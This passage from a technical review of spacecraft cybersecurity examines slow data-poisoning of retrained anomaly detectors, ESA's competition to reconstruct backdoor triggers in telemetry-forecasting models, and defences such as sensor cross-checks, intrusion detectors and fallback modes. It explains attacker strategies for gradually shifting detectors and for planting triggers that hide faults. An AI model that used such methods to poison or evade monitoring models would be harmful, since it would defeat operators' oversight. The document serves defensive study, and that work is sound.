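A fixed reference set does impose a limit. This is a block of trusted telemetry, perhaps from the first weeks in orbit, that operators include in every training set. Suppose it makes up a fraction $f$ of the data and the model simply learns the average. If $D_k$ is the shift in °C after $k$ updates, then

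$$D_{k+1}=(1-f)(D_k+0.5),$$

which approaches $0.5(1-f)/f$.

| How the model updates | Shift after 10 updates | Largest possible shift | Gap left after 5 °C of real ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs new data fully | 5 °C | No limit | None |
| Moves a fifth of the way | 1 °C | No limit | None, once the model catches up |
| 20% fixed reference data | 1.8 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C |
| 50% fixed reference data | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C |

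The drawback appears in the last column, where a gap of 1 °C or more would keep the alarm on for a healthy battery, so operators would eventually have to renew the reference data. A neural network also may not behave like an average, because it may give some data disproportionate influence.

### How much history the detector keeps

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved similar results for one of the simplest anomaly detectors. The detector averages its training points to find a centre and raises an alarm for any point farther than $r$ from it. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack.

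Let $n$ be the number of training points at the start, $i$ the number of false points added, and $D$ how far the centre has moved, in multiples of $r$. If the detector drops the oldest or a random point for each new one, the shift grows steadily, roughly as

$$D=\frac{i}{n}.$$

If it keeps every point, each new one counts for less, and

$$D\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

In the battery example, moving "normal" by 5 °C in steps of 0.5 °C corresponds to $D=10$. If $n$ is a week of readings, the attack takes ten weeks when the detector drops old data. If it keeps all its data, the attack takes at least $e^{10}-1$ weeks, or more than 400 years. But a detector that never drops old data also adapts very slowly to real battery ageing.

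Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a fraction $\nu$ of the new points. If the detector keeps accepting all the genuine points, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ times $r$, however long the attack lasts. This limit is about a twentieth of $r$ if the attacker supplies 5% of the points, and four times $r$ at 80%, which equals the 2 °C limit in the table if $r$ is 0.5 °C. A program that rewrites every battery reading controls all the new data, so this limit helps only if trusted data are mixed in.

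In a test on recorded web requests, attackers needed to replace no more than 35% of the training points to get an attack accepted. Web requests differ greatly from telemetry, but the test confirmed that the model shifts roughly in proportion to the number of false points.

### Experiments on detectors that retrain

The most relevant experiments on time series again come from water treatment. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) attacked a small reconstruction detector that was repeatedly retrained on recent data that had not raised an alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The attacker aimed to report a false water level so that a tank would overflow or run dry without an alarm. The plant's controller and the detector both received the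 false value, as a controller and detector sharing a satellite's software bus would.

The simpler of their two methods moves the readings halfway from normal to the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the altered readings go into the training data, the detector retrains, and the next step starts from there. The other method works backwards through the training process to calculate how each false reading would change the finished model.

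On SWaT data, the simpler method succeeded for all seven attacks when the detector examined two readings at a time, and for six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. A successful attack took between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a long stretch of readings. The elaborate method failed more often.

Lowering the alarm threshold and examining longer sequences each made poisoning harder. Running two detectors together also looked promising. On synthetic data, one attack required eight poisoned samples against a detector that examined short sequences and five against one that examined long sequences, but 62 against both at once.

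These experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. Each detector monitored only three or four channels, and Kravchik and colleagues applied the attacks to recordings, not to the running plant. Many of their synthetic attacks also needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. On a real system, natural changes or an observant operator might interrupt the attack.

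Two of the same researchers had reached almost the opposite conclusion in an earlier preprint, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). They used the same two types of method and reported that the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. The success of slow poisoning seems to depend heavily on the details of the detector, so neither result can safely be applied to spacecraft. No published experiment appears to have tested slow poisoning on spacecraft telemetry.

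### Training on the ground and on board

Retraining a model on the ground gives engineers time to inspect the data and test the new version before they upload it. They can also keep years of old telemetry for comparison. But one intrusion into the telemetry archive could affect the models for several satellites.

Onboard learning, which OrbitAI tried on OPS-SAT, does not train on the archive. But a spacecraft with little storage probably has to discard old readings, and Kloft and Laskov found that the shift grows steadily in that case. Engineers on the ground also may not receive the readings that changed the model. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* lists onboard training among the situations in which an auditor has to judge a model without its training data.

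Federated learning spreads training across several spacecraft. Each one trains a model on its own telemetry and sends only the changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, warn that one compromised spacecraft could pass a poisoned model to the others, though they didn't test this.

Averaging helps only if each satellite accurately reports the change in its own model. If one of ten satellites raises its expected battery temperature by 0.5 °C, the shared model moves by 0.05 °C. But a malicious program on that satellite could report a change of 5 °C and move the shared model by 0.5 °C. The coordinator could cap the size of each change or use the median instead of the average, but either method might also suppress a genuine difference, such as one satellite's battery ageing faster than the others.

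Thummala and colleagues point out that an attacker with command access could also exploit onboard training by increasing the number of training passes until the computer can't keep up or the power runs short.

### An early "poisoning" test that left the data alone

Thummala and colleagues ran their experiments in NASA's cFS flight software and OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI in a simulated flight environment. For the poisoning test, they used sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. They trained a linear model to predict one component of the vehicle's change in velocity from other velocity and angle measurements.

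The test assumed that an attacker had broken into ground systems and could write to the spacecraft's storage. The malware raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to between 0.5 and 0.9, then retrained the model on unchanged data. The test therefore shows that someone with write access can ruin a model's training, but not that false telemetry can poison the model.

| Model | Learning rate | Mean squared error |
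|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.001 | About 0 |
| Unattacked | 0.05 | 3 × 10²² |
| Unattacked | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Unattacked | 0.5 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Attacked | 0.62 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Attacked | 0.9 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

The unattacked model was already useless at a rate of 0.05. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ with the best value $\theta^*$, and its loss is $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step gives

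$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta^*=(1-\eta h)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

If $h$ is 50, a rate of 0.001 shrinks the error by 5% at each step. A rate of 0.05 reverses the error's sign and multiplies its size by 1.5 at each step, so after 100 steps the error has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

The first test of the new model would reveal errors this large. An attacker who could rewrite the model would do better to install one that gave plausible wrong answers. The paper reports only prediction errors, not the path of a simulated vehicle, so its warnings about failed landings are speculative.

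In the other experiment, malware added noise to video frames from the Perseverance rover's Mars landing, and an image classifier standing in for the rover's real navigation system could no longer find the craters. The attack corrupted the classifier's inputs at the time of use. The paper's more lasting contribution is its discussion of how design choices, such as training on board, give attackers different opportunities.

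### ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In 2025, ESA ran a public competition to find triggers hidden in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. It ended in August, and Kotowski and colleagues published the results in 2026.

The organisers used three channels from 14 years of real telemetry in ESA's anomaly benchmark. Their model was an N-HiTS network, which combines forecasts made at several time scales. ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt was developing forecasting methods with this type of model, which was a candidate for use in ground operations. The competition did not test the model on a spacecraft.

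Each model took 400 samples, ten minutes apart, and forecast the next 400. The organisers first trained a clean model, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each trigger. They took two equal stretches of telemetry, left one clean and repeatedly added the same pattern to the other. Each copy learned that one appearance of its pattern meant that another would follow. The pattern was 75 samples long (12.5 hours) and could affect any of the three channels. If $X$ is ordinary telemetry and $T$ the trigger, the result was roughly

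$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(X)\approx f_{\text{clean}}(X),\qquad f_{\text{poisoned}}(X+T)\approx f_{\text{clean}}(X)+T.$$

One of these 45 models was a decoy with no trigger, fine-tuned on clean data. Of the 44 triggers, 28 affected one channel, 10 affected two, and 6 affected all three.

The poisoned stretch covered more than five months of telemetry. It was a thirtieth of the full dataset but half of the data used for fine-tuning. The competition doesn't show whether a few corrupted days would be enough.

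Kotowski and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the telemetry pattern of a manoeuvre as the trigger, so that the model keeps forecasting another manoeuvre. They write that, in the worst case, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode. This could happen only if software or operators acted on the forecasts. A backdoor could also hide a fault from a detector that relies on forecasts. If the battery's temperature rose in the shape of the trigger twice in a row, the second rise would match the forecast and produce almost no residual. The competition did not test either outcome.

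Ordinary performance checks compare a model's forecasts with recorded telemetry. If the recording doesn't contain the trigger, the poisoned model performs almost exactly like the clean one. Testers can't try every pattern either, because a single channel would have about 4 × 10²² of them even if each of the 75 samples could take only two values. Kotowski and colleagues add that triggers are hard to find in the training data by eye or with simple statistics, and auditors may not have those data.

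### Reconstructing the triggers

Participants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 suspect models. They knew how long the triggers were and that each model would repeat its trigger, but not what the triggers looked like. For each model, they had to submit 225 values, 75 for each channel. The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{R},1\right).$$

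Here $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the true and submitted values, and $R$ is the range of the true trigger, with zero included. The final score was the average of this quantity over 30 models. Participants received feedback based on the other 15 during the competition.

| Submission | Final score (0 is perfect) | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| First place, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |
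| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Third place, Shotte | 0.057 | Not published |
| Organisers' method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| All zeros | 0.173 | None |

A submission of all zeros scored 0.173 because most triggers left two of the three channels unchanged. That makes 0.173, rather than 1, the right baseline for the winning score, which was about a quarter of it. Only half of the 217 teams beat the all-zero submission. About a third beat the organisers' method, many of them by reusing one participant's published program.

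The winner, Ambros Marzetta, started with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and adjusted them to find the pattern that each model repeated most strongly and accurately. The method then compared the model's forecasts with and without the current guess $\delta$:

$$G(\delta)=f(X+\delta)-f(X).$$

For the real trigger, this difference equals the trigger. Using the difference as the next guess often brought the guess closer to the real trigger.

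That shortcut works only when the backdoor makes the model repeat the trigger in its forecast. A real attacker could make a trigger produce a completely different pattern, or plant several triggers of unknown length. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the winning methods would not scale well to such cases.

The competition also provides little evidence about false positives, because it included only one clean model as a decoy. For that model, 170 teams correctly submitted zeros. The second-placed team entered the zeros by hand after its search failed to settle on an answer, so its program had not recognised the model as clean.

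### Keeping bad data out of the next model

Operators need to know where each training value came from so that they can remove the right data after an attack. A useful record would include the sensor, the flight software version, the route to the archive and whether the value was measured or filled in by software. Downlink authentication can't replace this record, because readings forged on board, such as those from the rogue star tracker program, would pass authentication.

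New telemetry can also spend a few weeks in quarantine before anyone trains on it. This gives operators time to exclude periods of jamming, unexplained alarms or suspected intrusion. Meanwhile, software can compare the data with a trusted reference model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) examines this kind of screening for models that predict how an environment responds to actions. Its method adds up small errors that persist, in a sum of the general form

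$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),$$

where $x_t$ is the latest prediction error and $k$ an allowance for normal errors. For the battery, suppose $k$ is 0.3 °C. Healthy errors average 0.16 °C, so the sum stays near zero. A steady offset of 0.5 °C adds about 0.2 °C a minute, and the sum passes 5 °C after about 25 minutes.

The paper also finds that attackers can weaken such screening by making poisoned data more like clean data. An offset of 0.2 °C would usually pass the battery test. If operators updated the reference model after each one, 25 such offsets would shift its baseline by 5 °C. A fixed reference model would probably catch the second offset, but it would also flag real battery ageing.

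General alarms for changing data are a poor substitute. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector, which looks for changes in a model's errors, on network traffic from connected devices. None of its alarms coincided with samples that the attacker had mislabelled, though 1 of 24 did in one test with added noise. Exact coincidence is a strict standard because a drift detector needs time to gather evidence. Still, operators who quarantined only the samples that triggered alarms would have missed nearly all the mislabelled ones.

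Before replacing the old model, operators can run the new one on a fixed test set that they never use for training. The set should contain known faults as well as healthy data. Suppose it includes a battery at 21 °C, which the original detector flagged as 1 °C too warm. After the first poisoned update, the model predicts 20.5 °C, the residual falls to 0.5 °C and the detector misses the fault. Operators can then catch the attack after one update instead of ten. Real ageing could cause the same failure, so an engineer would have to check other evidence, such as the battery's voltage, before accepting the new model.

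A fixed test set can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, so operators also need to search for triggers separately. A pattern found this way doesn't prove an attack, because the model may have correctly learned that a new sequence of commands repeats. Kotowski and colleagues therefore want spacecraft specialists to judge each pattern. They also suggest checking for suspicious differences between the parameters of the old and new models, which none of the top solutions they examined did.

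If these checks fail, operators need to restore an earlier model. They should keep every version with a list of the data and settings used to train it, including the learning rate and alarm threshold. If they discover in week 12 that corruption began in week 4, they can restore the model from week 3 and retrain from there without the bad data. When the corruption is a slow drift, it is hard to identify the week it began. The restored model will be out of date and may raise more false alarms until its replacement is ready.

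Kloft and Laskov analysed automatic rollback. When the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit, the system loads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. This restricts how far an attacker can shift the detector, but an attacker could also trigger the rollback deliberately to keep the model out of date. A spacecraft that learns on board would need to store the safe state where ordinary flight programs can't overwrite it. Otherwise, a program that falsified battery readings could also corrupt the saved state.

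## Checking the data and falling back safely

Safeguards on training data work over days or weeks, but a learned controller has about a second to decide whether to use a reading. The checks on readings must therefore be fast, and the spacecraft needs a safe fallback for when a reading fails them.

Most checks compare a reading with something the attacker may not control, such as another sensor, the laws of physics or an onboard clock. They usually fail against an attacker who changes the readings slowly or controls both sides of the comparison.

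### Comparing a star tracker with a gyroscope

Software can check whether the star tracker and the gyroscope give consistent measurements of the same movement. This example covers ten seconds of movement about one axis of a satellite that keeps its camera pointed at the ground. The sensor errors are invented but plausible for a small satellite.

The software subtracts the star tracker's first angle from its last and gets a rotation of 0.64°. The gyroscope's readings, 0.063° a second for ten seconds, add up to 0.63°, so the two sensors differ by 0.01°. With full three-dimensional orientations, the software would calculate the star tracker's rotation by multiplying the last quaternion by the inverse of the first and taking the angle of the result.

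To judge that difference, the software needs to know how much disagreement ordinary sensor error could cause. Over an interval of $T$ seconds, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sigma_D=\sqrt{2\sigma_s^2+(\sigma_b T)^2+N^2T}.$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the error of one star tracker reading (0.005°), which counts twice because the calculation uses two readings. The gyroscope contributes $\sigma_b$, the uncertainty in its constant offset (0.001° per second), and $N$, which describes its random noise (0.0017° per square root of a second) and partly cancels as it accumulates. Over ten seconds, $\sigma_D$ is about 0.013°. If the software allows three standard deviations, the limit is 0.04° and the readings pass.

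Suppose a malicious program adds an error to the star tracker's angle, either 0.5° all at once or growing by 0.001° every second.

| Interval | Difference from the jump | Difference from the drift | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5° | 0.01° | 0.04° |
| 100 s | 0.5° | 0.1° | 0.3° |
| 500 s | 0.5° | 0.5° | 1.5° |

The short comparison easily detects the jump, but a comparison over any interval misses the drift because the uncertainty in the gyroscope's offset grows just as fast. A gyroscope 100 times more accurate would detect the drift in about 20 seconds, but it would probably be too large and expensive for a small satellite.

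Attitude software often makes the problem worse by using the star tracker to correct the gyroscope's offset. If the software accepts the false drift, it adjusts the offset to match, and the two sensors then agree. The check should therefore use an offset measured during a trusted period, or limit how quickly the software may change the offset.

This comparison also misses a constant error that began before the interval, since subtraction removes it. A sun sensor could reveal this error because it measures direction rather than rotation, but a cheap one may be wrong by half a degree.

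When two sensors disagree, the software can use a third to decide which one to trust, provided the third fails independently of the other two. *Resilience Through Escalation* (Boumeftah, McKenzie-Picot and colleagues, 2025) points out that redundancy designed for random faults can fail against coordinated attacks because the duplicate units can all be affected together. For example, two star trackers from one compromised supplier could outvote a sun sensor that is working correctly.

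### Orbital and thermal physics

A satellite's position and speed have to fit together. Its orbital energy per kilogram is

$$\epsilon=\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{\mu}{r},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $r$ its distance from Earth's centre and $\mu$ a constant for Earth's gravity. Without thrust, this energy changes only slightly.

In *A physics-informed machine learning for detecting suspicious satellite maneuvers (orbital manipulation)*, Karunathilake, Yapa Abeywardena and Vecchini use this rule on the ground to check a learned detector's alarms. When the detector flags telemetry, their software compares the energy at successive moments. If the energy differs by more than 51,000 joules per kilogram, the software confirms the alarm. Otherwise, it discards the alarm.

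At 500 km, that tolerance corresponds to a change of 6.7 m/s in speed or about 12 km in average altitude. Many routine orbit corrections are below 1 m/s, so an attacker could fire the thrusters for a manoeuvre of that size and the software would discard the alarm. The energy check also misses a change in the direction of the orbit if the speed stays the same. Karunathilake and colleagues designed a check on angular momentum that could catch this, but validated only the energy check.

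They argue that their method still works if an attacker fools the learned detector, because the physics check doesn't depend on learned parameters. But their software runs the physics check only after the detector raises an alarm, so an attacker who prevents the alarm also avoids the physics check. Their data also contained no attacks, so they substituted anomalies from ESA's telemetry benchmark.

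Thermal physics gives a simpler check. A half-kilogram battery needs roughly 450 joules to warm by 1 °C. If its heater and internal losses can supply at most 5 W, it can't warm by more than about 0.7 °C a minute. The 15 °C jump at the end of the earlier replay would need more than 110 W, so software could reject it as impossible once it had ruled out a gap in the readings.

An attacker can get past this check by changing the reported temperature slowly. A real rise of 0.1 °C a minute would require only 0.75 W of heat, so a small change in load could explain a false one. A replay of a healthy orbit also obeys the laws of physics, so the check has a chance of exposing it only if it includes the present heater commands and battery current.

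### Age, rate and quality flags

Timing checks are simpler because they don't require a model of the spacecraft. Each reading can carry its measurement time, a sequence number and a flag that shows whether the value was measured or filled in by software. Before running a machine-learning model, the software checks that every input is recent enough and that the input window contains enough real measurements. A battery detector might accept readings up to two minutes old, while an attitude controller might reject anything older than a second.

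These checks catch frozen values, long queues, missing messages and the doubled message rate that a forger causes by publishing alongside the real sensor. The software should calculate the age of data with a counter that only moves forward, not with GNSS time, because spoofed GNSS time could make old data look new.

A forger who replaces the sensor completely can copy its schedule and set every flag to "good". Vanlyssel and colleagues' rogue star tracker program faked its headers and times in this way. Good timing and flags therefore show only that the data have arrived in the expected form.

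Even genuine, current data may be unsuitable for a model. A satellite tumbling after a collision may produce accurate gyroscope readings far outside the range used in training. Software can check that each input is within its training range, and check for unusual combinations of inputs, before it lets a learned controller act.

### Recognising a transmitter by its signal

Two radios of the same design send slightly different signals because their analogue parts aren't identical. A receiver can learn these differences and use them as a fingerprint. The method appeals most to operators of old satellites that have no cryptography and can't add it.

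In *Sticky Fingers*, Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues (2024) tested whether fingerprinting would make such a link easier to jam. If a receiver rejects messages with an unfamiliar fingerprint, an attacker might only need to distort the fingerprint to block genuine messages. They collected 540,066 messages from the Iridium communications satellites at a ground receiver over 33 days while adding different levels of noise. They also added artificial interference to clean recordings. Their fingerprinting model uses the start of each message, which is the same in every transmission, so any variation comes from the transmitter or the path the signal took.

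Disrupting the fingerprint took about as much power as jamming the message itself, or slightly more (a difference of 0.3 to 2 dB, at most a factor of 1.6). Fingerprinting therefore gave a jammer little or no advantage.

The method catches a forger who uses an ordinary radio. Smailes and colleagues cite earlier work in which precise laboratory equipment replayed a signal accurately enough to copy its fingerprint, but cheaper radios had limited success. Recognition also becomes less accurate as the reference message ages, so the receiver needs to update that message.

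A fingerprint, like authentication on the downlink, can't expose readings forged on board, because the satellite's real radio sends them. The Iridium test was also done on the ground. To check its command link this way, a spacecraft would need to recognise every ground station's transmitter.

### Radio-threat classifiers on a small processor

Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft*, tested classifiers small enough to run on board and look for attacks in radio signals. TinyML means machine learning on microcontrollers and similar small processors. They converted synthetic signals into 64-by-64 grids of values showing power over time and frequency.

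The classifiers had to label each patch as normal traffic or one of five attacks: uplink jamming, spoofing, payload manipulation, a compromised ground station or an unauthorised command. The test set had 300 patches, of which 179 were normal and only 12 showed payload manipulation. Le and colleagues report measuring the running times on a Cortex-M7-class embedded processor.

| Model | Accuracy | Time per patch | F1 for payload manipulation | Payload patches labelled correctly |
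|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.0% | 69.5 µs | 0.27 | 3 of 12 |
| Support vector machine | 94.3% | 102.1 µs | 0.36 | 4 of 12 |
| Small neural network | 94.7% | 99.6 µs | 0.42 | 4 of 12 |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 7,325.8 µs | 0.33 | 3 of 12 |

Le and colleagues reject the random forest as too slow, though its 7.3 milliseconds would be fast enough for a check made once a second. The neural network's reported speed is doubtful because its published layers require about 1.1 million multiplications per patch. At that speed, the processor would have to do 11 billion multiplications a second, several times what a processor of that class can do.

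According to the study, the results for payload manipulation were poor because altering a sensor value changes the message's content but leaves the transmission looking almost the same, whereas jamming adds energy to the signal. This explanation is right for real telemetry, where a radio classifier can't detect that an onboard program has replaced a battery reading of 35 °C with 20 °C.

However, it doesn't fully explain these results. All four classifiers had perfect scores for normal traffic, so they never labelled an attack as normal and confused payload manipulation only with other attacks. If manipulation had left the signal unchanged, they should have confused it with normal traffic. The synthetic patches probably contained clues that real attacks would lack. Le and colleagues also rated unauthorised commands as the hardest attack to detect, yet every model scored at least 0.95 on them.

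None of the 179 normal patches caused a false alarm, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7% (at 95% confidence). At one patch a second, that rate would mean more than 1,400 false alarms a day.

### Intrusion detectors that watch the bus

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attacker in commands, messages and software activity. According to *Beyond Obscurity*, by Davis, Slay and Arachchilage, the United States now requires space systems that support national security missions to detect intrusions onboard in real time.

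*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* describes an intrusion detector that monitors a CAN bus, wiring also common in cars. It uses two neural networks, one to examine when messages arrive and the other to examine their contents. The timing network had an F1 score of 99.59% for flooding and 90.23% for subtly altered messages. The content network scored 87.66% for replays. The developers trained the detector on data from drones and validated it on an engineering model of a CubeSat. The review found no confirmation that it has run in orbit.

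The lower score for replay fits the pattern from earlier attacks, since a replayed message can have valid contents. In *Towards Embedded Intrusion Detection in Satellites* (Lolive, Auriol and Nicomette, 2025), the content network runs on the ground to save satellite resources. An onboard model would therefore keep using replayed readings until the next contact.

These scores don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters more in operation because attacks are rare. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of normal one-minute windows would raise about 43 false alarms a day. If one window in 10,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 330 would be real.

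Lolive and colleagues are building their own detector in NASA's NOS3 simulator, where Vanlyssel and colleagues tested the rogue star tracker. The detector collects data at three points: where commands arrive, after the satellite decrypts them, and on the software bus. A command firewall rejects commands that are invalid or on a list of dangerous commands. Another component checks for commands that look harmless but do damage in combination.

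No detection or false-alarm rates have been reported for the detector yet. An attempt to model normal sequences of bus messages gave unsatisfactory results because the simulator's message order varied between runs. The detector also depends on trustworthy flight software, so an attacker who compromised that software could falsify the information the detector uses.

The Aerospace Corporation is developing a separate set of onboard tools with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its developers drew up a list of warning signs from the top 50 attacks in the SPARTA catalogue. Via Satellite (2025) reports that they plan to publish the finished tools and integrate them into NASA's cFS flight software. In *SpaceCOP*, a presentation of this work, Bailey and Tinney (2026) stress that "a valid command can still be malicious". A detector must therefore check whether a command makes sense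 at that point in the mission, even when its authentication tag is correct.

### Guarding one learned detector with another

A second learned detector added to check the first may fail for the same reason as the first. If both read the battery temperature from the software bus, both will classify a replayed value of 20 °C as healthy. If operators trained both on the same corrupted archive, both may also have learned to treat the same faulty readings as normal.

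The Aerospace Corporation has used a neural-network anomaly detector called DARS on US weather satellites, including Suomi NPP, to warn operators early of irregular patterns. This helps find faults, but such a detector can't verify the telemetry, because telemetry is its only input.

A second detector can help even when it reads the same data as the first. In Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning experiment, two detectors that read the same data in sequences of different lengths were much harder to defeat together than separately. But Tariq and colleagues found that changes designed for one model often worked on another, so a better choice is a guard that reads different evidence, such as the log of bus commands or the current drawn by a supposedly active star tracker.

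### Telling an attack from a fault

An anomaly score measures how unusual the telemetry is but doesn't identify the cause. Davis and colleagues propose a detector that measures how closely a satellite's current state matches its learned normal state. They expect both faults and attacks to reduce this match, so a low value alone can't distinguish a fault from an attack.

Separating them takes evidence that is more likely under one cause than the other. In terms of odds,

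$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{fault}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}.$$

Suppose one anomaly in 100 is an attack and the rest are faults. An unusual star tracker reading that is equally likely in an attack or a fault leaves the probability of attack at 1%. Now suppose the bus log also contains a command to disable the star tracker, and no operator sent it. If such a command appears in half of attacks but only one in 1,000 faults, the probability rises to about 83%.

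The probability of attack depends heavily on how often the satellite's own protection software sends that command in response to a fault. If it does so in one fault out of 20, the probability is only about 9%. Engineers therefore need records of real fault responses as well as a list of suspicious signs.

Evidence may also come from outside the spacecraft. *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space* (Roberts, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a ground system for ESA that could combine telemetry, commands, mission plans and computer logs with radio monitoring and space weather reports. A solar storm makes a natural cause more likely, and interference recorded near a ground station makes jamming more likely. The prototype doesn't yet use these outside sources.

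Roberts and colleagues trained an attack detector on records from a real ESA mission and tested it on simulated attacks. One method grouped similar log messages and looked for odd sequences. It raised too many false alarms to be practical, and most of its alarms came outside the attacks. Another method measured how much each message differed from its closest match in the normal records. It detected some attacks, including password guessing, jamming of telemetry reception and manipulated command plans. But in simulations that included ground station passes, it also raised false alarms at the start of each pass, when operators would be starting work with the satellite.

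An attacker may hide the evidence, so the absence of suspicious signs doesn't prove that the cause is a fault rather than an attack. The spacecraft can often respond before the cause is known. For example, a star tracker that is wrong by half a degree is unfit for use in both cases.

### What to do when a check fails

The mildest response is for the model to abstain. An anomaly detector that lacks good data should report "no result" instead of "healthy", while the ordinary temperature limits stay active. However, a fault that stays within those limits will go unnoticed until good data return.

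If only one channel is suspect, the software can ignore it, provided the model was trained to work without that channel. Otherwise the software has to insert a substitute value, which causes problems of its own. An attitude controller could ignore its star tracker for ten minutes and rely on the gyroscope. If the gyroscope had an offset of 0.001° a second, the pointing error would reach 0.6° in that time, or about 5 km on the ground from an altitude of 500 km.

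A learned controller can also hand over to a conventional one, which helps when the inputs are genuine but outside the learned model's training range. The handover doesn't protect against false inputs unless the conventional controller uses different sensors, so if the readings have a steady bias, the spacecraft should switch sensors before it switches controllers.

Safe mode is the last resort. *Space AI* (2025) says that automatic recovery in orbit usually isolates the suspected component, switches to a known safe configuration and keeps essential functions running until people on the ground can investigate. It adds that any learned recovery policy needs clear limits on its authority.

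The software also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. For example, it might reject the star tracker after three failed comparisons in a row but accept it again only after ten minutes of agreement. Without a longer test for return, a sensor with readings near the limit could make the satellite switch repeatedly between normal and fallback operation.

Boumeftah and colleagues simulated a satellite under jamming that could move through four levels, from normal operation to emergency. They compared fixed rules with rules that responded to conditions, in 5,000 runs each, and concluded that the responsive rules can substantially improve survival. However, they assigned abstract values and penalties to each level and set the crisis at a fixed time. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a jammer changed tactics to push the satellite into emergency mode.

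### Attackers who want the fallback

Every fallback gives an attacker a new target. Le and colleagues mention uplink jamming as a way to force a spacecraft into safe mode, and Lolive and colleagues' attack scenarios include a command to enter a fail-safe configuration at the wrong moment. In the earlier safe-mode example, repeated false alarms could keep a satellite out of service almost all the time.

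Less sensitive checks let more false data through, so it is usually better to choose a first fallback that disrupts the mission little. An attacker gains far less if a forged reading causes ten minutes of less accurate pointing than if it causes a six-hour recovery. The software can reserve safe mode for danger that independent measurements confirm, such as falling battery voltage together with falling current from the solar panels.

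Repeated triggers also need a limit. After a third failure in a day, the satellite could keep the learned controller off and run on a conventional controller and the remaining sensors until operators respond. The attacker would still succeed in disabling the learned controller, but the satellite would keep working. This rule suits an Earth-observation satellite better than one docking with another spacecraft. During docking, even a short loss of accuracy can be dangerous, and the safest response may be to back away.

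No single check covers all four kinds of corrupted data. The table includes the authentication, replay and training safeguards from earlier sections.

| Data problem | Useful defences | What can defeat them | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late | Age limits, message counts, gap flags | False flags or a manipulated clock | Abstain, or use a prediction for a limited time |
| Forged | Bus authentication, limits on who may publish, independent sensors, physics checks | A compromised sensor with a valid key, or control of several sensors | Ignore the channel |
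| Replayed | Authenticated counters, added control signals, comparison with current commands | Control of all related channels, or of the sensor that signs new messages | Ignore the channel and use other sensors |
| Subtly altered | Accurate independent sensors compared over long intervals, trusted reference data for retraining | Changes smaller than normal sensor error | Limit the model's authority and ask operators to check |

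## How likely these attacks are

Attackers regularly jam and spoof the signals that satellites use. But no public report confirms that anyone has falsified sensor readings or harmed a machine-learning model aboard a satellite in orbit. Frequent jamming and spoofing are weak evidence that these onboard attacks are likely, because attackers can interfere with GPS for years without reaching a spacecraft's software bus.

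### Attacks on signals and ground systems

Peled and colleagues compiled a record of more than 200 satellite incidents. Attacks on communication links are the most frequent category, followed by attacks on ground systems, and the most common effect is loss of service. In the earliest cases, from the 1960s and 1970s, states jammed broadcasts. By the 2010s, state-backed groups were using malware and stolen passwords to get into ground stations and mission control networks. Satellites have measured weak GPS reception over conflict zones, which is direct evidence that interference also reaches orbit.

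These incidents can't be used to calculate a rate of attack. Peled and colleagues counted a wave of false GNSS signals that affected many flights over one region as a single incident. They also included suspected attacks and some demonstrations on real equipment, such as a 2013 spoofing experiment in which researchers from the University of Texas at Austin diverted the yacht *White Rose of Drachs*. The number of active satellites rose from about 4,900 in 2019 to more than 12,000 in 2025, so a rise in incidents doesn't show that each satellite is at greater risk.

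Counts in headlines need even more caution. *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) reports 407 cyber operations that year, about twice as many as Peled and colleagues collected for more than six decades. The two totals measure different things. Poirier searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources, where attackers may exaggerate their successes.

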